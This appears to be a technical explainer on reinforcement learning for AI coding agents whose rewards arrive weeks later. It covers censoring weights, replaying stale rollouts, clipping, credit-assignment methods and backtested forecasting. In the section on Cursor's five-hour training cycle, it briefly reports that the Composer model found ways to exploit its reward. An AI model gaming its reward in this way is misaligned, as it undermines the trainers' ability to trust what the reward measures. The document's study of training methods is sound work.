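The early scores provide limited information. They reward an agent for foreseeing failures in the first week, such as a crash at start-up, which may have little in common with an overload at the end of the month. Using day-7 results to improve the day-90 number assumes that early and late failures have similar causes, which would have been false for the Microsoft defect.

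### Weighting the settled claims

A third remedy keeps the early failures and corrects for the missing successes. It weights each settled claim by one divided by the probability that a claim with that outcome would have been settled by now. Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

In the example with ten changes a day, a success can be settled by day 120 only if the change was merged in the first 30 days. The chance of that is 30/120, so each settled success gets a weight of 4. A failure that happened 30 days after merging is visible if the change was merged in the first 90 days. The chance of that is 90/120, so the weight is 1.33. A failure on the first day after merging gets a weight of almost 1. With these weights, the 285 successes count as 1,140 and the 41 failures count as about 60, so the weighted failure rate is 5%, which matches the true rate.

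The score stays proper here, despite the earlier result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The chance that the team sees the claim at all also depends on the outcome, and the weight exactly cancels that dependence. A success has one chance in four of being counted and counts four times, so its average contribution is the same as if the team had waited for every window to close.

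This method lets the team learn from 41 failures instead of the 15 in the completed cohorts, and when failures are rare, they provide most of the information. But it needs stronger assumptions. The team must know the probability that a change has been settled, which is easy when it depends only on the merge date. The merge date must also be unrelated to risk, apart from differences the team has accounted for. If the agent spent its first month on documentation and then moved to the payment service, all the settled successes would come from documentation, and the weighting would use them to represent payment changes that are still open.

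The weights are also unreliable when few windows have closed. On day 93, only changes from the first three days can have been confirmed as successes, so each success would get a weight of 31, and fewer than 30 changes would represent more than 850. Before day 90 the method fails completely, because there are no confirmed successes to weight.

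## How can reinforcement learning use a reward that arrives weeks later?

Training systems usually discard a rollout once the model has learned from its score. For the retry change, the system has to keep the rollout for three months, until the window closes, and then use it to train a model that has usually changed since.

### Storing and replaying a rollout

For the retry change, the procedure would run as follows:

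1. Store the rollout. The system saves the task, everything the agent wrote, everything its tools returned and the 5% forecast. It also saves the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. Wait until the window closes on 1 June, and a little longer if incident reviews are still open.
3. Fetch the outcome from the commit history and the incident reviews.
4. Fill in the reward, for example the negative Brier score of the forecast.
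5. Replay the rollout. The current model writes nothing new. It reads the stored text and calculates the probability it would now give to each of the same tokens.
6. Update the model to favour the above-average rollouts. The update skips text that came from tools, because the agent didn't write it.

The last step compares several rollouts, so the agent should forecast the same finished change several times. One outcome can then score every forecast. Separate attempts at the task would each produce different code, and the team would merge at most one, so forecasts for the others would have no outcome to be scored against.

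Software can do part of the third step. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes a bot that Cursor released in September 2026. The bot follows a change from the pull request to production and flags regressions. A team could save those flags as evidence, but it would still have to apply its rule for deciding the cause to settle the claim.

Engineers can easily forget to save the token probabilities in the first step, and recovering them later is hard. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* that the version of the model that wrote a rollout may no longer exist when the trainer trains on it. Engineers can keep the old weights, run a second model only to calculate these probabilities, or calculate them just before each update. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model give slightly different probabilities even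 with identical weights, so a careful system records both. At four bytes per number, two numbers for each of 131,000 tokens take about a megabyte, far less than a copy of the model.

### FutureWorld and a one-day wait

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) is the clearest working example. Its system collects questions from 72 websites about upcoming events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day. It produces about 2,000 questions a day and keeps 500, chosen to cover many subjects.

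At 20:00 each day, an agent receives questions that should resolve the next day. It makes four attempts, or rollouts, at each question and must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, fills in the negative Brier score as the reward and trains the model on the completed rollouts. A rollout without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

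Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so a run of easy questions cannot explain the improvement. Accuracy generally rose, the Brier score improved and the calibration error fell. They show these gains only in graphs, without exact numbers.

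The result is good evidence that the loop works, but weaker evidence that the agents learned to judge risks for themselves, because they could visit prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices imply probabilities. An agent could improve a lot by learning to find the market price and repeat it. That would not help it predict the consequences of its own changes, such as whether a retry limit will stay in place until June, because no market covers them.

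### Questions without an answer

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no answer when the system looked for one. Some websites published late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues dropped these questions. With 500 questions a day and four rollouts each, that wastes about 713 of the 2,000 daily rollouts, including many on questions whose answers would have appeared a day or two later. Han and colleagues name this as a limitation.

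Dropping questions can also bias the forecasts if an answer is more likely to be missing for one outcome than the other. Suppose that 150 of the 500 events happen, and that the answer is missing for half of these but for only 30% of the events that don't happen. The system then drops 180 questions, or 36%, close to the actual share. Only 75 of the remaining 320 events happen, so the agent learns a base rate of 23% when the true rate is 30%. Han and colleagues didn't report whether answers were missing more often for one outcome.

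A software team would face the same problem if incident reviews took longer than expected. Serious incidents probably need the longest reviews, so a system that checked once on 1 June and dropped every unfinished case would lose some of the worst failures. Checking again each week until the review is complete takes almost no extra work.

### From one day to ninety

FutureWorld's one-day delay tests the bookkeeping but hardly tests the effect of the model changing before the reward arrives. The model goes through only roughly one daily round of training between producing a batch of rollouts and receiving their reward. With a 90-day delay and the same daily rounds, it would go through 90. The experiment lasted eight days, so with a 90-day delay it would have ended before the first reward arrived.

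Another difference is that the result of the retry change depends on code the agent wrote, while the temperature in Dallas is the same whichever agent forecasts it. When a newer model writes different code, we may learn little about its mistakes from an old outcome.

A simulation can cover a long period in little real time. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had agents buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. Restaurants that received too little cut their orders weeks later. The researchers trained an open model by restarting saved quarters between day 60 and day 85 and rewarding it when it finished with more profit than the original run. On a business it had not seen, the trained model still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 without the training. The difference of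 $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The trained model kept its promises to customers more consistently. But because the 90 days were simulated quickly, the study can't show how well a model learns from a rollout that an earlier version of it produced three months ago.

### Correcting for a model that has changed

Rollouts from an older version of the model are off-policy data, meaning they reflect what that version tended to do. Suppose the old model made 100 forecasts about the retry change, half of them 5% and half 1%. After other training, the model now writes 5% in 80 cases out of 100. If the system treats the stored forecasts as current, it gives the 1% forecasts too much influence.

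The standard correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by the importance ratio:

w = (probability of the rollout under the new model) / (probability under the old model).

The 5% forecasts get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the 1% forecasts get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The 50 stored forecasts of 5% then count as 80 and the 50 forecasts of 1% count as 20, which matches how often the current model makes each forecast.

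This works well for a single choice, but a rollout consists of thousands of tokens, and its ratio is the product of the ratios for all of them. Small changes multiply into enormous weights for a few rollouts and tiny weights for the rest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

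The effective size of 100 rollouts is 100 if they have equal weights and close to 1 if one rollout has nearly all the weight. The table shows roughly what happens to 100 stored rollouts if each token's probability has moved up or down at random by a fixed percentage.

| Tokens the agent wrote | Effective size if each token moved by 1% | Effective size if each token moved by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 78 |
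| 1,000 | 90 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 1 |

A coding agent can easily write 10,000 tokens. After a large change in the model, the team might wait three months for 100 outcomes and then learn from only one of the rollouts, which may be unusual for reasons unrelated to retry logic.

Huang and colleagues saw this in training on mathematics problems, with rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the model's behaviour changed abruptly and its accuracy dropped. They had already capped each rollout's weight at 8, so a cap alone did not prevent the collapse. When they shrank each update in line with the effective sample size and changed the baseline they subtracted from the rewards, training stayed stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. Smaller updates do slow the learning from each batch.

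### What clipping does to old forecasts

Many systems handle changed probabilities by clipping, usually token by token. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the update ignores a token from an above-average rollout once its ratio exceeds 1.2, because the model has already become more likely to write it. The update also ignores a token from a below-average rollout once its ratio drops below 0.8. Clipping therefore keeps a batch of rollouts from moving token probabilities further and further in the same direction.

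Clipping can undermine a proper scoring rule when the forecasts are old. Suppose the model used to write 5% and 1% equally often but now writes 5% in 80% of cases, and each forecast is a single token. The ratios of new to old probability are then 1.6 for the 5% forecasts and 0.4 for the 1% forecasts. If the change failed, the 5% forecasts scored above average and the 1% forecasts below, so clipping removes both from the update and the model learns nothing from the failure. If the change was sound, the 1% forecasts scored better, and clipping doesn't stop the update from making 1% more likely and 5% less likely.

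The stored successes therefore pull the model back towards 1% while the failures have no effect, even if the true risk is 5%. The failures affect training again only when the model has moved most of the way back to its earlier behavior. A team that replays old forecasts should check calibration separately for claims that failed and claims that didn't, because the average reward could hide this shift.

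Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, show that the clipping limits are hard to choose. They generated one large batch of answers to mathematics problems and made 1,024 updates from it, instead of the typical four. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removed more and more of the data and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

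They traced the collapse to below-average answers containing a token that the current model had become extremely unlikely to write. The tokens after it continue a text the model would almost never produce, but the update still adjusts them at nearly full strength. Dropping these answers entirely kept training stable. With this rule and four large batches, accuracy matched or beat that of ordinary training for four of five models. Old data can therefore be more useful than the usual practice suggests. However, the mathematics answers in these experiments are much shorter than a coding agent's session, and none of the rewards arrived late.

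Another way to keep training stable is to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how many updates the trainer made before the model generating the rollouts received the new weights. The largest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number, so ten times as many updates required about one-tenth the learning rate. Lowering the rate too little only postponed the collapse, and the reward could keep rising in the meantime. A few weeks of good results therefore would not prove that a system for replaying 90-day-old forecasts is stable.

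### Replaying rewards and imitating rollouts

Even a tiny difference between the old and new models can grow during replay. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved all the rollouts and rewards from a successful training run on mathematics problems. They then repeated the updates in the same order, starting from the same original model. If the arithmetic had been identical, the second run would have matched the first. Instead, its accuracy rose briefly, then fell almost to zero by step 100. A replay with capped importance ratios kept up with the original run until about step 600, then deteriorated sharply.

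Sheng and colleagues blame the practice of subtracting the average reward. This is harmless with fresh rollouts, but once the new model differs from the old one, the subtraction pushes the new model further away, which makes the next push stronger.

Training the original model to imitate all the saved rollouts, both right and wrong, worked much better. Across four benchmarks, the copy's accuracy was on average within about one percentage point of the first run's. This doesn't solve the problem for the retry forecast, though, because the saved rollouts had improved over time as the first model received immediate rewards. An agent's saved forecasts don't improve this way during a 90-day wait, so imitating all of them would only teach the next model to forecast as the old one did.

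Imitating only the best-scoring forecast for each change would be worse, because the model would mostly learn to copy the forecast closest to zero. About 95% of changes are sound, and for a sound change the lowest forecast always scores best. *Future-as-Label* (2026) proposes having the current model make new forecasts about events that have already resolved, which avoids stale rollouts altogether.

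### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor avoids most of these problems because its users react to an edit within about an hour and its training cycle takes only five hours. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions with Composer, the company's coding model. The company tests each new version before release to make sure it isn't worse.

Jackson and colleagues chose this speed to keep the data fresh. User reactions are a noisy reward, and even with fresh data the company needs large batches to see any progress. The researchers expect older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison with real users, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains are useful, but they reflect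 how people react soon after an edit, and Composer also found ways to exploit the reward.

Engineering cannot shorten the cycle for a 90-day forecast to five hours, because most of the wait is for events outside the training system. A team could keep the data fresh by freezing the model until the outcomes arrive, but then it could update the model only about four times a year, which few companies would accept for their main coding model. The March post reported results for Composer 1.5, and on 19 May Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported the release of Composer 2.5. A 90-day forecast that Composer 1.5 made in March would have resolved after Composer 2.5 appeared.

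Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 started from the same open model, but according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor is now training new models from scratch. A new model may divide text into different tokens. The stored probabilities would then no longer line up with its own, and the old rollout would be of little use for training. The team could still use the recorded outcome by showing the new model the old change and scoring a new forecast.

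A separate forecasting model would make the wait easier to manage, because the team could update it every three months and replace the coding model at any time. But the forecaster would always learn from code that older agents wrote, so it might misjudge a new agent with different weaknesses.

Cursor may soon face longer delays itself. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background before a user looks at the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. A 90-day outcome is a more extreme case, with one clear result per change after a much longer wait.

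### How much does delay cost in theory?

The theory of online learning measures the effect of delay in terms of regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, minus the total reward the learner received. If the best fixed strategy was to always report 5%, which would have received a total of −50, and the agent received −53, its regret is 3. A learner can succeed even if its total regret keeps growing, as long as its regret per forecast shrinks towards zero.

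Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how delay affects regret in two kinds of problem. In stochastic problems, where outcomes are drawn independently from fixed probabilities, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. In adversarial problems, where outcomes can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner, delay multiplies the regret.

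Suppose an agent makes ten forecasts a day and each takes 90 days to resolve, so 900 are always open. In the stochastic case, the extra regret is at most about the number of open forecasts times the expected loss from each mistake. If the agent reports 1% when the risk is 5%, each mistake adds an expected 0.0016 Brier points, so the delay adds at most 1.44 points in total, or about 0.00013 per forecast over three years. The agent repeats its mistake for 90 days before the first outcomes arrive, but after that each outcome is as informative as if it had arrived immediately.

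In the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learner for each open forecast. Each copy waits for its own result before it forecasts again, so 901 copies share the data. If a learner without delay has regret of at most f(n) after n forecasts, the delayed system has regret of at most

901 × f(n/901).

For a typical f(n), which grows with the square root of n, this is about 30 times the regret without delay. The agent would need 901 times as many forecasts to reach the same regret per forecast. These are upper limits, but Joulani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this multiplication of regret is unavoidable in the worst case when each outcome reveals how every possible report would have scored, as it does under the Brier score.

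Software is closer to the stochastic case, because causes of failure such as banks and traffic aren't adversarial, and similar changes probably fail at similar rates from month to month. The stochastic result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. This assumption fails if the team records failures immediately and successes on day 90, but it holds if the team scores whole cohorts after their windows close.

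The bounds are still too optimistic for a large language model because they assume that a late result is as useful for learning as an immediate one. The experiments with old rollouts show that a model that has since changed may learn little from them or even collapse. Failure rates also drift as people change the code and its surroundings. A lesson about retry logic that stays true for a year is still useful for nine months after a 90-day wait, but if the team rewrites the payment service every quarter, the code will have been replaced by the time the result arrives.

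## When a change fails, which decisions should be penalised?

Suppose the retry change fails. On 17 March, another team cuts the time the payment service waits for the bank from ten seconds to two. At the month-end peak on 30 April, many of the bank's answers take longer than two seconds. The service retries each of those calls up to three times, which overloads the bank's system and stops payments. The incident review names both changes, so y = 1 and the agent's 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025.

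Engineers want to know which of the deployed changes caused the outage. A trainer also wants to know which step of the agent's work introduced the fault, and whether 5% was a poor forecast given what the agent could have known on 2 March. The answers can differ, as these variations on the story show.

| What happened | Change at fault | Step at fault | Was 5% a poor forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage needed both the extra retries and the shorter timeout | Both | Turn 3, where the agent chose three retries with no pause between them | Not if about 5% of such changes fail |
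| The shorter timeout would have caused the outage even with one retry | The timeout change | None | Not if about 5% of such changes fail |
| The outage needed both changes, and the agent had ignored a failed load test | Both | Turn 3 | Yes, it was much too low |
| Nothing failed, but the agent had ignored a failed load test | None | Turn 3, though the fault stayed hidden | Yes, it was much too low |

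In the last row, a careless forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Reviewers can detect the carelessness from the agent's log, but not from a single score.

### Dividing the blame between changes

In the survey of credit assignment quoted earlier, Zhang defines the credit for an action by an experiment in which one restores the situation just before the action, runs it with the action and with an alternative, and compares the average rewards. Engineers could do something similar by replaying the traffic of 30 April on a test copy of the service, with a simulated bank, under all four combinations of old and new settings.

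If an outage happens only when both new settings are combined, undoing either change would have prevented it, so each change seems fully to blame. One way to divide the blame is the Shapley value, which averages the harm each change adds over every order in which the changes could be made. Whether the retry change or the timeout change comes first, the first does no harm and the second causes the outage, so each gets half the blame. If three conditions must coincide, as in the Microsoft outage, each gets a third.

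Half shares add up to one outage, so they suit a tally of the harm each team's changes caused. They are less suitable as a penalty, because an agent penalised for only half of an outage has too little reason to prevent one that it could have prevented alone. If the team also used half shares to score forecasts, recording y = 0.5, the Brier score would reward the agent for reporting its expected share of the blame, but an engineer deciding whether to merge needs the probability of a failure. The team should therefore keep y = 1 in forecast scoring whenever the review names the change.

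Without such a replay, records can mislead. If the agent adds a pause between retries mainly when it works on fragile services, changes with a pause may fail more often than changes without one, even though the pause helps. Zhang gives a small mathematical example of this problem, in which two worlds produce identical records but the same action helps in one and harms in the other.

### Why one late reward teaches slowly

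Suppose the reward is −1 if the change fails and 0 if it doesn't. With a 5% failure rate, the average reward is −0.05. GRPO and similar methods give every turn in a rollout the same advantage. If the trainer subtracts the average from each reward, every decision, including any mistake, gets −0.95 in a failed rollout and +0.05 in a successful one.

Over many changes, the undeserved penalties and rewards cancel out. How long that takes depends on how often changes fail. Suppose the agent leaves out the pause in a quarter of its rollouts, and that this doubles the risk from 4% to 8%, for an overall rate of 5%. After n changes, the measured difference between the two groups has a standard error of

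√(0.04 × 0.96 / 0.75n + 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.25n) = 0.588/√n.

The true difference of 0.04 equals two standard errors after 864 changes, about 43 of which will have failed. On a benchmark where agents fail half their tasks, if a choice doubled the risk from 40% to 80%, the difference would equal two standard errors after 24 attempts.

Even after 864 changes, the missing pause would not be the only choice that appeared to contribute to failure. If each rollout contains 63 other choices with no effect, about three of them will show a difference of two standard errors by chance. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the same choice recurs in a recognisable form in every change.

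Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single success-or-failure reward, the useful signal per action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a one-turn task. But later in the survey, Zhang says no fixed multiplier applies, because the noise also depends on how the actions are related and what baseline the trainer subtracts. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In one study Zhang cites, agents given a single reward per episode fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

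### Return decomposition

One remedy is to divide the final reward among the steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a second model to predict the final reward from the part of the rollout it has seen so far. The reward for step t is then the change in that prediction:

reward for step t = (prediction after step t) − (prediction after step t − 1).

For the retry change, the result might look like this:

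| Point in the rollout | Predicted risk of failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | −0.05 |
| Turn 3: three retries, no pause | 8% | −0.03 |
| Turn 40: a switch that turns the new limit off | 6% | +0.02 |
| All other turns | No change | 0 |
| The change fails | – | −0.94 |

The rewards still add up to −1, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that keeping the total the same leaves the best policy unchanged. If the trainer reinforces each turn only by its own reward, the documentation gets no penalty and turn 3 gets a small one. The remaining −0.94 is not assigned to any turn, which is reasonable because most of the failure came from events after the agent had finished.

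The prediction model can also assign blame to the wrong step. Because the final diff shows three retries and no pause, a model could leave its risk estimate unchanged at turn 3 and raise it only when the agent displays the diff. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by giving the model the differences between consecutive steps. They also warn that wrong predictions can create spurious rewards.

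The RUDDER paper compared the method with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on 52 Atari games. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and PPO on 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays before the reward, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. For the retry change, though, the prediction model would have to learn from about 43 failures in 864 changes.

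### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much more common an action is in rollouts that ended that way. Let π be the probability that the agent takes the action, and h the probability that it took the action given the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

h/π = (probability of the outcome after the action) / (probability of the outcome overall).

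A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference. The advantage of an action in a rollout with total reward Z is then

(1 − π/h) × Z.

With the failure rates used above, 40% of the failed changes lack a pause, compared with 25% of all changes.

| Choice | π | h after a failure | h/π | Advantage if the change fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | −0.375 |
| Pause | 75% | 60% | 0.8 | +0.25 |
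| A choice with no effect | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Under GRPO, all three choices would get −0.95 after a failure. Here, the harmless choice gets zero, and adding the pause gets a small reward even though the change failed. After a success, Z = 0, so all three choices get zero. On average, leaving out the pause gets 0.08 × (−0.375) = −0.03, which is exactly how much worse than average that choice is.

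The calculation is correct only if h is accurate. Among 43 failures, the measured share without a pause would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so 40% is only two standard errors above 25%. The team still needs 864 changes to learn that the pause matters. Once h is known, the method can reduce noise in later updates. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open problem.

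### Hindsight methods for language-model agents

Zhang covers 69 papers published up to 31 July 2026 and sorts them by the unit that gets credit (a token, a reasoning step, a turn or a whole agent) and by how they calculate that credit. Several newer methods build directly on the two older ones. SPA-RL, for example, follows RUDDER in training a small network to estimate progress after each step.

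HCAPO brings hindsight credit to agents without training a separate model for h. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the agent's own model the successful final state and calculate how likely it would then be to write each of its earlier actions. The steps are:

1. For each action, average the log-probabilities of its tokens given the successful outcome, and convert the average back into a probability.
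2. Divide that probability by its mean over all actions in the rollout, and clip extreme values. The result is the ratio ρ.
3. Multiply the final reward by ρ to get a separate value for each action.
4. Standardise these values and add them to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

The calculation takes only 8.3% of training time, because the model only reads existing text. But step 2 compares an action with the other actions in its rollout, while the original formula compares it with its own usual probability. A routine command that the model nearly always writes can therefore get a high ratio without having helped. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell whether an action caused it or was just lucky, and treats these scores as estimates relative to the model unless someone checks them by rerunning the task from a restored state.

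GraphHCA calculates the ratio from the results of other attempts. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that if each action leads to one definite next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio for success is

ρ = (chance of success after the step) / (chance of success before it).

The credit for a step is the logarithm of this ratio. The method estimates the chances by merging identical states from eight attempts into one graph, then working back from the successes and failures at its ends. This took 0.06% of each training iteration's time.

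The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Each paper reports its own figure for GRPO.

| Source | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GRPO | 73.4% | 75.4% |
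| Zhu and colleagues | GraphHCA | 96.9% | 82.4% |

The gains on ALFWorld are large in both papers. The gains on WebShop are less clear because the GraphHCA paper's GRPO score is higher than HCAPO's own score, so some of HCAPO's gain may come from differences in setup.

When failures are rare, a decision's effect is easier to see in the ratio of failure chances than in the ratio of success chances. If 95% of changes succeed and leaving out the pause lowers the chance of success to 92%, the ratio for success is 0.97, which is hard to tell from 1, while the ratio for failure is 1.6. A team would also want to count all the observed continuations from a state rather than only the best one, which is almost always a success. Zhu and colleagues found that judging each state by its best continuation lowered a smaller model's success on ALFWorld from 95.7% to 90.1%.

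*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also compares attempts. The agent cites the earlier turns it considers important. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn, that turn gets a larger penalty. On difficult search questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.5 points higher with Self-Credit than with the best competing method.

All these experiments give the reward when the episode ends, so they test a delay in steps but not a wait of weeks. The newer methods also compare several attempts at the same task, each with a known outcome, but a merged change provides only one attempt.

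### Why forecasts are easier to train than code

Suppose the agent writes four versions of the retry change and the team merges one. Only the merged version gets an outcome, so it is the only one scored. Its reward is therefore also the group's average, which makes its advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

The trainer could instead compare the result with the results of other changes, but a success might then mean only that the task was easy. The team could also run each of the four versions on a quarter of the payments. This would work if a fault affected only its own quarter, as a crash would, but if one version overloaded the bank, payments would fail under all four versions.

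Forecasts about the merged version don't have this problem, because they all share its outcome. Suppose the agent looks at the finished change four times and reports 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the group-relative advantages are:

| Forecast | If the change is sound | If it fails | On average, if the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.013 | −0.132 | +0.0056 |
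| 5% | +0.011 | −0.074 | +0.0065 |
| 10% | +0.003 | +0.018 | +0.0040 |
| 20% | −0.027 | +0.188 | −0.0160 |

The lowest or highest forecast scores best on any one change, but the honest 5% forecast gets the largest average advantage over many changes. All four forecasts are about the same code, so differences in reward can't come from the task. The update can also be restricted to the text the agent wrote after finishing the code, so that a bad outcome doesn't penalise harmless programming decisions.

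Sampling more forecasts doesn't produce more outcomes, so the team still needs hundreds of merged changes to tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

An evaluator can also use one outcome to score forecasts made at different times. AlphaBet, the news-forecasting system of Ye and colleagues, forecasts each question on several dates before it resolves, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on all the tasks gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 when each event had only one date. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. In the payment example, the agent could forecast again on 17 March, after the timeout change, and both forecasts would be scored on 1 June.

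This setup still leaves some useful decisions unrewarded. In one version of AlphaBet, the agent kept notes from one date to the next, but its Brier score was no better (0.630). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each reward applied only to that date's forecast, so the agent was not rewarded for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

The same advantage applies to actions that don't change the merged code. If two rollouts start from the finished retry change and only one runs another load test before forecasting, the trainer can score both forecasts against the same outcome. It can then learn whether the test was worth running, but it can't use this method to learn whether to add a pause.

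### Missing evidence or a poor estimate?

A forecast can be poor because the agent didn't look for evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it had. Ye and colleagues separate the two by comparing three probabilities: the best forecast from all the evidence available that day, the best forecast from the evidence the agent gathered, and the forecast it reported. The information gap is the distance between the first and second, and the reporting gap is the distance between the second and third. They prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the two gaps add up to the expected loss the agent could have avoided. With the Brier score, each gap is the average squared difference between the two probabilities.

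Suppose 5% of changes like this one fail, and the agent could run a load test in which the bank fails half of all requests. The test would show an overload for 10% of these changes, of which 32% later fail. Of the other 90%, only 2% fail. An agent that skips the test can do no better than 5% for every change, so its information gap is

0.1 × (0.32 − 0.05)² + 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.05)² = 0.0081.

If it also writes 1% when its evidence supports 5%, it adds a reporting gap of 0.0016.

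| Part of the expected Brier score | Size |
|---|---|
| Unavoidable, even with the test | 0.0394 |
| Information gap from skipping the test | 0.0081 |
| Reporting gap from writing 1% instead of 5% | 0.0016 |
| Total | 0.0491 |

The agent loses five times as much by skipping the test as by understating the risk. Better calibration alone would recover only the 0.0016 lost by understating the risk, so a trainer in this situation should mainly reward the agent for running the test.

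The timeout change of 17 March is in the unavoidable part, because no test on 2 March could have revealed it. Zhang calls this an "information gap", meaning that no available action could have supplied the missing facts, and counts it separately from a decision error, where the agent knew enough but chose badly. By that standard, the agent should not be penalised for missing the change. Zhang adds that most current methods don't make this distinction and assign credit by outcome alone.

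Ye and colleagues measured how much training improved a news-forecasting model's search for evidence and its use of that evidence. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that could not search. The untrained model's Brier score improved from 0.702 to 0.686 when it read the articles found by the trained model. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Better use of evidence therefore improved the score about four times as much as better search, but the ratio could be quite different for code, where the agent can create new evidence by running a test.

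A software team could run a similar check on the retry forecast. It would save the files and test results that the agent had seen on 2 March and give them to several other models. If those models also forecast about 5%, the agent probably judged its evidence reasonably well. The team could then run the load test the agent skipped, using the saved version, and ask the models for new forecasts. If these jumped to 30%, that would suggest the agent's mistake was skipping the test.

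## Can the wait be shortened?

A team that needs hundreds of settled forecasts can get the first ones without waiting 90 days by having an agent forecast old changes in its repository, ones whose outcomes are known, as if they were new. For changes merged today, the team can use early signals, such as the error rate among the first customers to get the new version, in place of the final outcome.

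### Forecasting events that have already happened

Backtesting means asking a forecaster about past events while showing it only what people knew at the time. *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, turns this kind of test into a training method. It trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on questions about the news:

1. Freeze a collection of news articles at a past date, leaving out articles with missing or unclear dates.
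2. Use only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about a later event.
3. Have a separate model find the answer in later news, and drop the question if the answer is uncertain. This model never sees the forecasts.
4. Show Qwen the question and the earlier articles, and collect four forecasts.
5. Score the forecasts at once with the log score, and reinforce those that beat the group's average.

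The 5,120 training questions were dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all resolved after Qwen's stated knowledge cutoff. The tests used later questions, 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 generated the same way as the training questions.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
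| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2472 | 0.2175 | 0.2432 | 0.1732 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.2390 | 0.2289 | 0.2481 | 0.1864 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1793 | 0.1042 | 0.1979 | 0.0598 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.2111 | 0.1905 | 0.2260 | 0.1695 |

Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated questions. It also halved the calibration error on the Metaculus questions. The trained model beat a model seven times its size on both sets.

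However, the untrained model barely beat the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The comparison doesn't include a forecaster that always predicts the base rate, so some of the gain may come from learning how often such events happen. A few training questions from late January also probably resolved in February, after the date of the first test forecasts, so they could have leaked a little information about the test period.

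### What would carry over to code

Version control makes it easier to restore the past state of code than of news. A training system could rebuild the payment service's code as it stood on 2 March 2026, show the agent the finished retry change, let it run the tests and ask for a 90-day forecast. A separate program would read the later commits and incident reviews to determine y. If a company merges 5,000 changes a year and 5% of them fail, each year of complete records would provide about 250 failures to learn from.

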